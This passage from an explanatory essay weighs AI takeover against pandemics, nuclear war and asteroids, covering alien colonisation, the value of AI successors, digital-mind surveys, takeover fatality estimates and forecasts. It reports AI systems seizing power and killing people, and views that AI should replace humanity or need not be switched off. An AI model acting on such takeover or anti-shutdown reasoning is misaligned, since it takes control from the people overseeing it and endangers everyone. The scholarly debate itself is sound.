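
The factor of three thus holds only if aliens are nearly as good as humans and the AI's future is worth almost nothing. Whether an AI's future could have value is a separate question. If aliens would do harm, even a worthless AI could be better than plain extinction, because it would keep the aliens out.

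A second species on Earth would strengthen the case against the AI. Suppose such a species has a 30% chance of evolving, takes all the space humans would have taken, and is as good as humans. If it does not evolve, aliens take their 70% of that space. Then s is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, and stopping a worthless AI is nearly five times as important as stopping plain extinction. But aliens make no difference to Harling's comparison, because they are equally free to come after the pathogen or the asteroid.

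These figures also depend on the assumptions that whoever reaches a region first can keep it and that the AI would expand at all. One commenter doubted that anyone could be very confident that the AI would expand, since AI could cause a catastrophe without a single system taking over and spreading into space. If the AI had only a 50% chance of expanding and otherwise left space to the aliens, the factor of 3.3 would fall to about 2.2. If there were only a 15% chance that aliens existed, and they took 70% of the space when they did, the factor would fall to about 1.1.

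### Riché's case for a different priority

Riché develops the argument from two hypotheses. The first is that civilisations from elsewhere would claim most of the resources humans could have claimed. The second is that a civilisation descended from humans would do about as much good with each unit of resources as the others would. If both are true, the distant future depends little on whether humans spread into space and much more on how well they behave if they do.

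In a later post, Riché estimated that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources, assuming that people should count the choices of their exact copies as their own. If those civilisations used the resources as well as humanity would, and an AI would do nothing of value with them, stopping the AI would be at least six times as important as stopping an extinction that left no AI behind.

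The two hypotheses would lower the priority of preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics, although such catastrophes would still kill billions of people now alive. They would also change the aim of AI safety. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of creating a civilisation that spreads into space, and half of such civilisations would have good values. Raising the chance of spreading to 60% raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 25% to 30%. But if aliens would use the space equally well, the extra expansion achieves little, because half of the additional civilisations would still have bad values.

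Riché suggests that, in case alignment fails, developers could give early AI systems a preference against settling space and remove it later if the systems proved willing to accept correction. It is unclear whether this preference would survive in a system whose other values had gone wrong.

### Whether successors would share our values

The second hypothesis is harder to assess. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that what people would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brain structure. If so, a civilisation descended from humans is more likely to share those values than one that evolved separately. They also think beings with different values would more often want things that are neutral to us than the opposite of what we want. That suggests *a* is below 1 but not far below zero,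 though indifferent beings can still cause great suffering as a side effect.

Species related to humans might be more similar. A commenter on Harling's post imagined a civilisation descended from cats, which would love its kittens as other mammals love their young. But Brian Tomasik expects the average replacement to be less compassionate than humans. He thinks a replacement might be kinder than humans if it resembled bonobos, but much less kind if it resembled chimpanzees. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, points out that the evidence comes from a single species with a mixed record, which includes growing concern for strangers and factory farming.

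These doubts also matter to pessimists about humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that someone who expects human expansion into space to do harm should probably expect alien expansion to do more. On Finnveden's figures, aliens would otherwise take 70% of the space that humans would occupy, so such a person should prefer humans to expand if aliens would do more than about 1.4 times as much harm in the same amount of space.

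#### Cooperation without shared values

Another commenter on the alien colonization post argued for leaving room for aliens even if their values are nothing like ours. The argument, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, depends on the universe containing many civilisations that reason in similar ways. If people on Earth decide to protect resources that others could use, their decision is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will do the same, and some of those reasoners will be protecting resources for beings who share human values. This cooperation requires no communication, and neither does the deal that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine between humans and the finders of their archive.

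The argument works only if a choice can be worth making because of what it indicates about distant strangers, even though it has no effect on them, an idea many decision theorists reject. It also requires the strangers' choices to be linked to ours closely enough to justify what we give up, and nobody knows how to measure that link. Someone who accepts the argument could give weight to aliens' interests without admiring anything they would do, and would have another reason to stop an AI from taking space the aliens could have used.

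## Whether surviving AI systems would continue what humanity began

AI systems that took control of the world would already be in place when the last person died, with working factories and most of what people have ever written. A new species would need millions of years to evolve, and aliens might never arrive. People disagree more about AI successors than about any others, and their estimates of s for an AI in the loss formula range from above 1 to below zero.

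### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Whether an AI that kills everyone causes human extinction depends partly on what "human" means. The philosopher Émile Torres starts from a minimal definition, under which human extinction has happened if humanity existed at one time and no longer exists at a later time. Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include an AI built on Earth. If such an AI killed every human being, humanity in this sense would survive. Torres thinks the killing would then be more like genocide than "omnicide", the killing of everyone.

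Greaves and MacAskill use "human" more narrowly, to cover *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones. To count as human in this sense, an AI would have to be a descendant and matter morally about as much as a person does.

| Meaning of "human" | AI without moral status kills everyone | AI with full moral status kills everyone |
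|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | extinction | extinction |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | survival | survival |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | extinction | survival, if the AI counts as a descendant |

No definition can settle how good the AI's future would be. Even on Bostrom's usage, the first case would probably be an existential catastrophe, because most of the potential for desirable development would be permanently lost. Torres's practical worry is that two people who agree that human extinction must be avoided may want opposite things, since one may be trying to build the beings that the other wants to prevent. That disagreement becomes visible if "human extinction" means only the end of *Homo sapiens* and s includes the value of whatever follows.

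### Three ways for an AI to end humanity

Torres doubts that AI will kill everyone, but asks how each family of views about extinction would judge its doing so. The answer depends heavily on how AI would kill people.

Suppose an AI persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that having children is wrong, and humanity fades out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. On a further-loss view, this is a colossal tragedy, though perhaps less bad than a massacre. Most pro-extinctionists would be pleased, especially if the AI did little other damage to the environment.

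If the AI instead kills people with drones and engineered diseases while sabotaging farms, banks and governments, nearly everyone condemns the killing. The three families of views disagree only about what comes after it.

An AI might also kill everyone at once, without warning or pain. Equivalence theorists would disagree about this case. Those who agree with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies would find little to object to, while others would say that 8 billion people had lost the rest of their lives.

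In Torres's discussion of further-loss views, the AI has no moral value of its own. Some of these verdicts would change if the AI systems could feel. Benatar thinks a world with no conscious life would be better, and a conscious AI civilisation that spread through space would take the universe further from that than humanity has. Someone who thinks extinction is bad because it prevents good lives would have to ask how much of that loss the AI systems made up for.

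### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argues that people who hold the total view have mostly skipped this question. They usually argue for preventing extinction because of how much value the future could hold. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, no civilisation would follow, so even a slight reduction in the risk would be worth more than almost anything else. Barnett accepts this reasoning for asteroids. But an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies, and the total view counts welfare no matter who has it. The argument therefore applies to AI only if the AI civilisation would contain much less welfare than a human one, and Barnett has seen few serious attempts to show that it would.

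Barnett gives several reasons to doubt that a world of surviving AI systems would lack value. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness has therefore probably evolved more than once, and it may be common in complex minds. AI systems also learn largely from human writing, so they would pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Even an AI with strange goals could get satisfaction from them, and Barnett does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

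Barnett also doubts that humans do much to increase total welfare. Few people are utilitarians, and apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for instance as food. They tend to prefer small, rich populations to large ones and to leave wild land alone, whereas an AI might cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that, on the total view, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. He still thinks alignment is worth pursuing for the sake of people alive now, whose deaths he would regard as a disaster.

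This argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the value of s. If s is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its expected value is 1, and the expected loss from the AI catastrophe is only D and H. If 0 is much more likely than 2, the expected loss also includes most of V. Barnett's critics mostly try to show that the low values are more likely.

### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an "uninhabited society", which is technologically advanced and builds complex structures but contains no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. If an AI left such a society behind, s would be 0. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, expects something like this. He predicts that an AI that wiped out humanity would not want other happy minds around and would not become happy itself.

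One of Barnett's critics suggests why machines might be intelligent without having feelings. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to help it learn. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal settings from outside, and in the usual methods the model never receives the reward signal as an input. Feelings may therefore solve a problem that AI systems do not have. This would also weaken Barnett's point about octopuses, since they too have to learn and act with one nervous system. But the critic gives the idea only about a 20% chance of being roughly right, which is far too low to support a confident estimate that s is 0.

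Some people would not require the AI systems to be conscious. On a version of the total view that counts satisfied preferences, an AI civilisation could have great value even if nobody in it felt anything.

### Whether anyone would try to create good lives

Another critic thinks the everyday economy would contribute little to total welfare under either humans or AI. A computer running minds designed to be happy could produce far more welfare than the same computer running a factory, so most of the value would come from whoever set out to create good lives.

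Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose resources devoted to creating good lives produce 1,000 times as much welfare as the same resources used for anything else. A human civilisation that devoted 1% of its resources to this would produce about 11 units of welfare, 10 of them from that 1%. An AI civilisation that devoted nothing to it would produce 1 unit, so s would be about 0.09. If the AI civilisation devoted 0.5%, s would be about 0.55, and at 2%, about 1.9.

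Barnett replies that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it for selfish reasons. The critic accepts this but expects there to be few selfish beings. Ten billion people enjoying themselves would use only a tiny part of a galaxy's resources, unless someone also wanted more people to exist.

The critic who suggested that AI systems may not need feelings also offers a simple model of why humans would be more likely than AI systems to try. Suppose a civilisation could hold any of a million different values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism. A future that gave equal weight to each human value would give utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000, while an AI whose values were drawn at random from the million would give it an expected weight of 1 in a million.

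Barnett answers that the same reasoning would make the next generation of humans look alarming, because nobody can guarantee their values either, and utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critic thinks future humans will share much more with present ones than an AI would. The random draw is the weakest part of the model. If there were a 10% chance that an AI trained on human writing kept the full set of human values, the human advantage would fall from 1,000-fold to about 10-fold. That would still put s near 0.1 for someone who cares only about utilitarian goals.

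The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks people view AI successors too favourably because they compare them to children. He considers corporations an equally realistic comparison, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

These open questions are also a reason to keep humans in charge for now. If people later decided that AI systems would make better use of the universe, they could hand it over, but they could not undo a takeover. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if people would choose well, and he sees no special reason to trust the human species to do so. He adds that everyone alive now will be replaced anyway, by later generations if not by AI. These are reasons to value the option less, but even a modest chance that people would choose well gives it some value.

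### People who would welcome a successor

Some people go further than Barnett and hope that AI will replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". It describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. The topic was how to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take their place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the article, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

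Faggella requires that the successor be worthy. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he told the Wall Street Journal that "opposable thumbs" would not be the "eternal locus of all moral value and volition". Someone could agree with this and still think the first AI able to take over would be a poor successor.

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and Patel's *Richard Sutton* introduces him as one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In interview excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. If AI becomes smarter than people and so could become more powerful than them, he sees no reason why it shouldn't. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he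 began his answer with "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He also argues, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that people should not resist their rise.

The main condition in these remarks is superior intelligence, a condition much easier to meet than Faggella's. Bostrom's uninhabited society could meet it. In comparing AI systems to children, Sutton also assumes that the systems have interests of their own, which is disputed.

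Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. These views are consistent if AI minds matter much more than human ones, but a successionist who thinks conscious minds matter still has to explain why killing 8 billion of them would be acceptable. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay about this movement, thinks many forms of succession would obviously be bad but that it is too early to rule out every form.

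Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider an artificial successor only as a last resort. They think humans have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent human extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, a successor might preserve and pass on that value. Even a successor without feelings could keep a record of what people had done, and perhaps look for ways to bring about conscious life again. The plan would help much less against a hostile AI, which would have a motive to seize the successor's computers.

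### Killing, dying out and uploading

Even people who could accept AI systems as successors might reject ones that killed to take humanity's place, because it is hard to think of humanity's murderers as its worthy heirs.

The total view has no separate place for this objection, because the killing is counted in D, the later welfare is counted in s, and neither depends on whether the successors deserve their inheritance. But the killing is also evidence about s, because an AI that killed 8 billion people for being in its way would have shown that it gave little weight to the welfare of other minds. That makes a future full of good lives less likely but does not rule one out, since many peaceful societies descend from conquerors and later AI systems might not keep the goals of the first.

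AI could also replace humans without any killing. People might keep having too few children to maintain the population, while AI systems did more and more of the work, until the last humans died of old age. D would then be small, since nobody would die early. It is less clear that anyone would have consented, because no generation would choose the whole process, and each might have less power to reverse it than the one before.

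People might instead choose to become digital themselves. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works. If everyone chose to live on in this form, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but people's memories, friendships and unfinished projects might all continue. On further-loss views like Knutzen's, very little would be lost.

The answer then depends on whether the emulations are conscious, and whether they are the same people as the originals. If consciousness requires living tissue, and the process destroys the original brain, universal uploading would kill everyone. The emulations would still talk just as their originals had, so nothing they said would reveal the mistake.

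Participants in an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), mentioned a well-known argument against the idea that consciousness depends on biology. Suppose a conscious brain were gradually replaced with artificial parts that kept it working in the same way. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to disappear at some point while the person went on thinking as before, which seems implausible. Some participants still thought that a biological substrate might be necessary.

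Barnett uses a different thought experiment to test how much people care about the species itself. In one scenario, everyone alive lives another 100 years in a utopia, then humanity dies out painlessly and conscious aliens take over. In the other, everyone lives two brutal years and dies painfully, and a completely new set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would prefer the first. If he is right, the survival of the species is not what people care about most, but they could still care about it a great deal, because the second scenario is so horrible for everyone alive.

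### Whether digital minds are likely, and how many there might be

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

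| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone or something will create one eventually | 73% |
| One exists by 2030 | 20% |
| One exists by 2040 | 40% |
| One exists by 2050 | 50% |
| One exists by 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly the number of digital minds would grow if the first were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. The averages were much longer, about 89 and 498 years even excluding those who answered "never", because a few participants expected very slow growth. One argument for fast growth was that enough effective computing power for a trillion digital minds might already exist when the first one appears. They would need about 10<sup>27</sup>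 operations per second if each needed as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use.

These judgments are speculative, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. AI specialists and digital minds specialists each gave a median of about 50% for 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%.

Most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, which Caviola and Saad defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. An AI might therefore be able to take over before any AI was conscious. The value of its future would then depend on whether it later created conscious minds. Some participants thought AI systems might do so out of curiosity, while others thought they might have no reason to.

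Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of consciousness by counting AI systems with observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, squares the total, and divides by 225 to get a "mindedness" score with a maximum of 1. A virtual friend gets 14 out of 15 points, for a mindedness score of 0.87.

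There could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, according to Shiller, who combined an estimate based on the likely demand for products such as virtual friends, tutors and robot pets with one based on the likely supply of AI chips. The 95% range spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects computing power to be sufficient for most purposes, so the total depends more on how comfortable people are with AI systems that resemble persons.

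Many of these minds would be inactive most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would be equivalent to about 36 million running continuously.

Neither study estimates what an AI would create after taking over. Most of the digital minds Shiller considers exist to serve human customers, who would be dead or powerless after a takeover. The studies make it more plausible that AI successors could have lives that matter, but offer little guidance on how many such lives a misaligned AI would want.

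### The value of an AI future

Anyone who compares an AI catastrophe with an asteroid impact must estimate the value of the AI future as a fraction of the value of the human one. This fraction is m from the earlier comparison with aliens. If the AI systems are humanity's only successors, s equals m, and the fraction of V lost is 1 − m. The values below are illustrative.

| Expectation about the AI future | m | Share of V lost |
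|---|---|---|
| Nobody in it is conscious, and only conscious lives count | 0 | 100% |
| It contains some welfare as a by-product | 0.1 | 90% |
| It is as good as a human future | 1 | none |
| A worthy successor does twice as well as humans | 2 | V doubles |
| It contains more suffering than happiness | −0.5 | 150% |

Someone who is unsure which row of the table is right can average the values, weighted by probability. If the rows have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20%, 5% and 5%, in order, m is about 0.3, and an AI catastrophe destroys about 70% of V. The average is very sensitive to the worst case. If the value in the last row were −10 instead of −0.5, m would be about −0.18, and the AI future would be worse than an empty universe even though its most likely value would still be zero.

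People who accept the procreation asymmetry cannot use this fraction. They believe happy lives add no value to the human future, so it cannot serve as the standard. They have to compare the amount of misery in each future instead.

Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Some expected developers to design digital minds to be happy, or the minds to modify themselves to be happier. Others expected developers to neglect their welfare, people to mistreat them, or training to make them suffer. After a takeover, the AI systems in charge might be able to make themselves happy, but the minds that worked for them would have only as much well-being as suited those systems' goals. If fear or stress made those minds work better, an AI indifferent to suffering could create enormous numbers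 of frightened or stressed minds, much as people keep billions of chickens in cages without wishing them harm.

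## How AI risk ranks under each measure

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, half of humanity or nobody. Its rank depends on which of these outcomes a person has in mind and how they measure the loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst outcomes of AI by three tests: whether any humans are alive, whether human civilisation has kept or can regain the capacities it needs, and whether people have real influence over its direction. Permanent failure on the first test is human extinction, on the second an irreversible collapse, and on the third permanent disempowerment. One outcome can fail several tests. Some examples show how such outcomes fit the loss formula:

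| Outcome | Humans alive | Who runs civilisation | Terms in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a disease | some | humans, if they recover | r may be high |
| Automated infrastructure fails and nobody can ever rebuild it | some | nobody | r = 0 |
| People hand over decisions and cannot take them back | nearly all | AI systems | D near 0, r = 0, s = m |
| AI systems seize power and kill half of humanity | half | AI systems | D large, r = 0, s = m |
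| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | none | AI systems | D at its maximum, r = 0, s = m |

In the last three rows, r is 0 because humans never run civilisation again, and m is the value of the AI future as a fraction of V. These rows differ mainly in D. The number of people the AI systems kill therefore matters little to someone who thinks V is enormous, except as evidence about what else the systems would do. The first row describes a pandemic, and anyone who counts it as AI risk should still give it a pandemic's r, q and s.

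### How many people a takeover would kill

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about 50% of people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls the subject very speculative. He counts people as dead if the AI systems change them into very different people without their consent.

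Greenblatt starts from the case where AI systems have effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive. Everyone would then die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth fast enough to boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so a slight motive might be enough. The AI systems might care a little about people, or someone else who cared, such as aliens they met later, might offer them something in return for keeping people alive.

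He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at 20%. The AI systems might be impatient, for example, or locked in a race with rivals, or might never get round to such a minor goal. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that people survive the growth. He raises this to about 75% because some AI systems might care much more about people, or might not want fast growth. He then adds two other causes of death:

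| Cause | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a high share die | 15% |
| AI systems that want people dead | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | kills about 25% on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

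The main objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans and still not spare them. A billionth of all reachable resources could be an entire galaxy. One commenter points out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that liked having humans around, but liked an extra galaxy more, would take the galaxy every time. Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a little, as people do all the time. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter answers that this reflects a human insensitivity to scale, which an advanced AI would be unlikely to share.

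If the critics are right, only a strong motive would protect people. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at about 30%, so the chance that industrial growth kills most of humanity could then be as high as 70%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligent AI could satisfy almost any such goal better by using the Earth's matter and energy for something other than people. Greenblatt agrees that this would happen if the AI systems had no motive to spare anyone, but disagrees about how likely they are to have some small motive to do so. No one has observed an AI able to take over the world, so both sides are extrapolating from weaker systems and from human behaviour.

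Many surveys do not separate extinction from severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event and matched 89 people's answers from before and after. They asked for a single probability covering both outcomes, so someone who expected nobody to die could still give a high answer.

### A pandemic and a takeover

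Suppose an engineered pandemic kills 99% of people, with r = 0.9, q = 0.9 and s = 0.3, while an AI takeover kills 50% and humans never regain control. These values are illustrative.

The pandemic kills 8.1 billion people and the takeover kills 4.1 billion, so the pandemic is about twice as bad by deaths. By the share of the future lost, the pandemic destroys 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.16 of V, while the takeover destroys 1 − m. The takeover is therefore worse if m is below 0.84, meaning that the AI future is less than 84% as good as the human one. If m is 0.3, as in the earlier averaged example, the takeover destroys 0.70 of V, more than four times as much as the pandemic.

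This can outweigh the extra deaths even if V is not enormous. With m at 0.3, the two events are equally bad when V is about 7.4 billion lives, about a quarter of the 30 billion future births that Geruso and Spears project.

But if birth rates stay as low as they expect, the population might remain at a hundredth of its former size after the pandemic. With q at 0.009, the pandemic would destroy 0.96 of V and be worse than the takeover unless m was below about 0.04. People who rank the takeover first because of the future at stake usually assume that a population can grow back after a disaster.

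The next table adds a war and an asteroid impact, again with made-up values. The war kills 60% of people, close to the 5 billion deaths in one model of a war between Russia and the United States. The asteroid is large enough to threaten even scattered survivors.

| | AI takeover | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Large asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people killed | 50% | 99% | 60% | 99.9% |
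| r | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| q | none | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Share of V lost:** | | | | |
| if only a human future counts | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| if successors also count | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| if successors count and the population never grows back | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The takeover ranks last by deaths and first by the loss of a human future. It still ranks first here when successors are counted, but it would drop below the asteroid if m were above about 0.43. If survivors never regained their numbers, it would fall to third, almost level with the war.

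An equivalence theorist needs only the first row of the table. Someone who values objects for their own sake would also need to know whether the AI systems would dismantle the Earth for materials. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the whole planet would also probably take less than a billionth of their resources. The table also leaves out aliens. On the figures given earlier, counting them could make preventing a takeover about three times as important as preventing an extinction that left space open to them.

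### How likely each catastrophe is

If the pandemic and the takeover were equally easy to prevent, someone who counts only deaths should worry more about the pandemic when it is more than half as likely as the takeover. Someone who counts the share of the future lost, with m at 0.3, should worry more about the pandemic only when it is more than about 4.4 times as likely. Between those two ratios, they will disagree about which risk matters more.

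In 2020, Ord gave the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made separate estimates for extinction and for lesser disasters. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000.

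The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives more recent figures from one person, who calls them poorly thought out but trusts them more than the available aggregate forecasts.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Forum post: existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
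| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | not separate | not separate | not given |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely of these to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was the most likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their extinction figure by their catastrophe figure shows roughly how often they expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction: about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. The experts' median estimates for AI were higher, at 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

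A test based on deaths also misses a takeover that leaves most people alive. Ord's 10% includes that outcome, so part of the gap between his figure and the tournament's comes from what each one counts rather than from disagreement about AI.

The tournament is now mostly of historical interest because it ended before ChatGPT was released. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that later took place, and experts 24.6%. This is a reason to give the experts' answers more weight, but a limited one, because someone can foresee fast progress and still be wrong about where it leads.

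#### Whether AI could kill everyone

A team of three at RAND, an American research organisation, took a different approach in 2025. Instead of estimating a probability, they asked whether AI could succeed in killing every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then looked for ways to prove it wrong:

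- **Nuclear weapons:** Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.
- **Pathogens:** A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves and AI would still have to find them.
- **Greenhouse gases:** Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places. Much more powerful industrial gases might not, if AI could arrange their production on a vast scale without anyone stopping it.

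Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to intend it, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while avoiding discovery, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers this very hard but not impossible, and thinks none of it could happen by accident.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would have billions of years to find the last isolated communities. It adds that rulers in the past were able to kill off a population even with simple technology.

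The RAND findings weaken the argument that AI would kill people in a quick massacre more than they weaken Greenblatt's 25% estimate. Most of that estimate comes from industrial growth after a takeover, which would kill people as a side effect, as turning a forest into a car park kills animals. The findings apply more directly to the deaths he attributes to the takeover itself, which account for only about five of the 25 percentage points.

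His figure is also conditional on a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, his estimate implies a 2.5% chance of extinction, close to the 3% that the tournament's experts gave.

### The Existential Choices debate

For a week in March 2025, participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, debated and voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives.

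This definition moved most AI risk from one side of the debate to the other. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century and struggled to think of an AI catastrophe that would leave "only charred ruins" and no AI survivors. Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the key scenario. It would spare most other species, but he found it plausible that none of them would ever develop technology as humans have.

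William MacAskill preferred to ask about a point of no return. An event this century might kill humans and most other mammals, and if no technological species ever evolved again, intelligent life from Earth would end. He put the chance of that at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn put it at about 90%, because he expected a superintelligent AI to wipe out the biosphere and did not think such an AI would matter morally. The gap between their estimates therefore reflects disagreement about both how dangerous AI is and whether it could count as a survivor.

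Only some voters followed the definition of extinction. In the comments on *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. He thought the risk of literal extinction came mostly from future wars. William Kiely said he had ignored the definition when voting, complaining that it completely changed the meaning of the question. Tremlett considered counting only AI systems with moral value as survivors, but Cotton-Barratt warned that people might then never agree on what extinction was. Two people with the same fears about AI could therefore vote on opposite sides, so the overall vote is a poor guide to how worried the participants were.

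Greenblatt avoided the problem by listing outcomes in a comment on Tremlett's announcement. From best to worst, his tentative order was:

1. an enlightened human society that shares his moral views
2. human control about as democratic as today's
3. a human dictatorship
4. human extinction that spares other primates
5. the destruction of all life on Earth
6. a takeover by misaligned AI
7. the destruction of all life on Earth in a universe without aliens to use the space
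8. various futures with vast amounts of suffering

Greenblatt expected most AI takeovers to leave people alive, yet he considered them worse than an event that kills every living thing on the planet. This was because he gave aliens about a 50% chance of settling most of the space humans could have reached, and expected them to share human values much more than the AI systems would. By death toll, the extinction event would be worse.

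### MacAskill's model of surviving and flourishing

The debate treated survival and the quality of the future as rivals. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, combines them in a model that he developed with Philip Trammell:

**expected value of the future ≈ S × F**

S, for surviving, is the probability that no event this century locks in a future worth almost nothing. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation survives. MacAskill measures F against a "best feasible" future, one better than 99.99% of the futures he thinks possible.

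*Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. If S were 99% and F were 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first.

The loss formula cannot measure this kind of gain because it uses the expected human future as its standard. In this example, a catastrophe that destroys all of V would destroy only a tenth of the value of a best feasible future.

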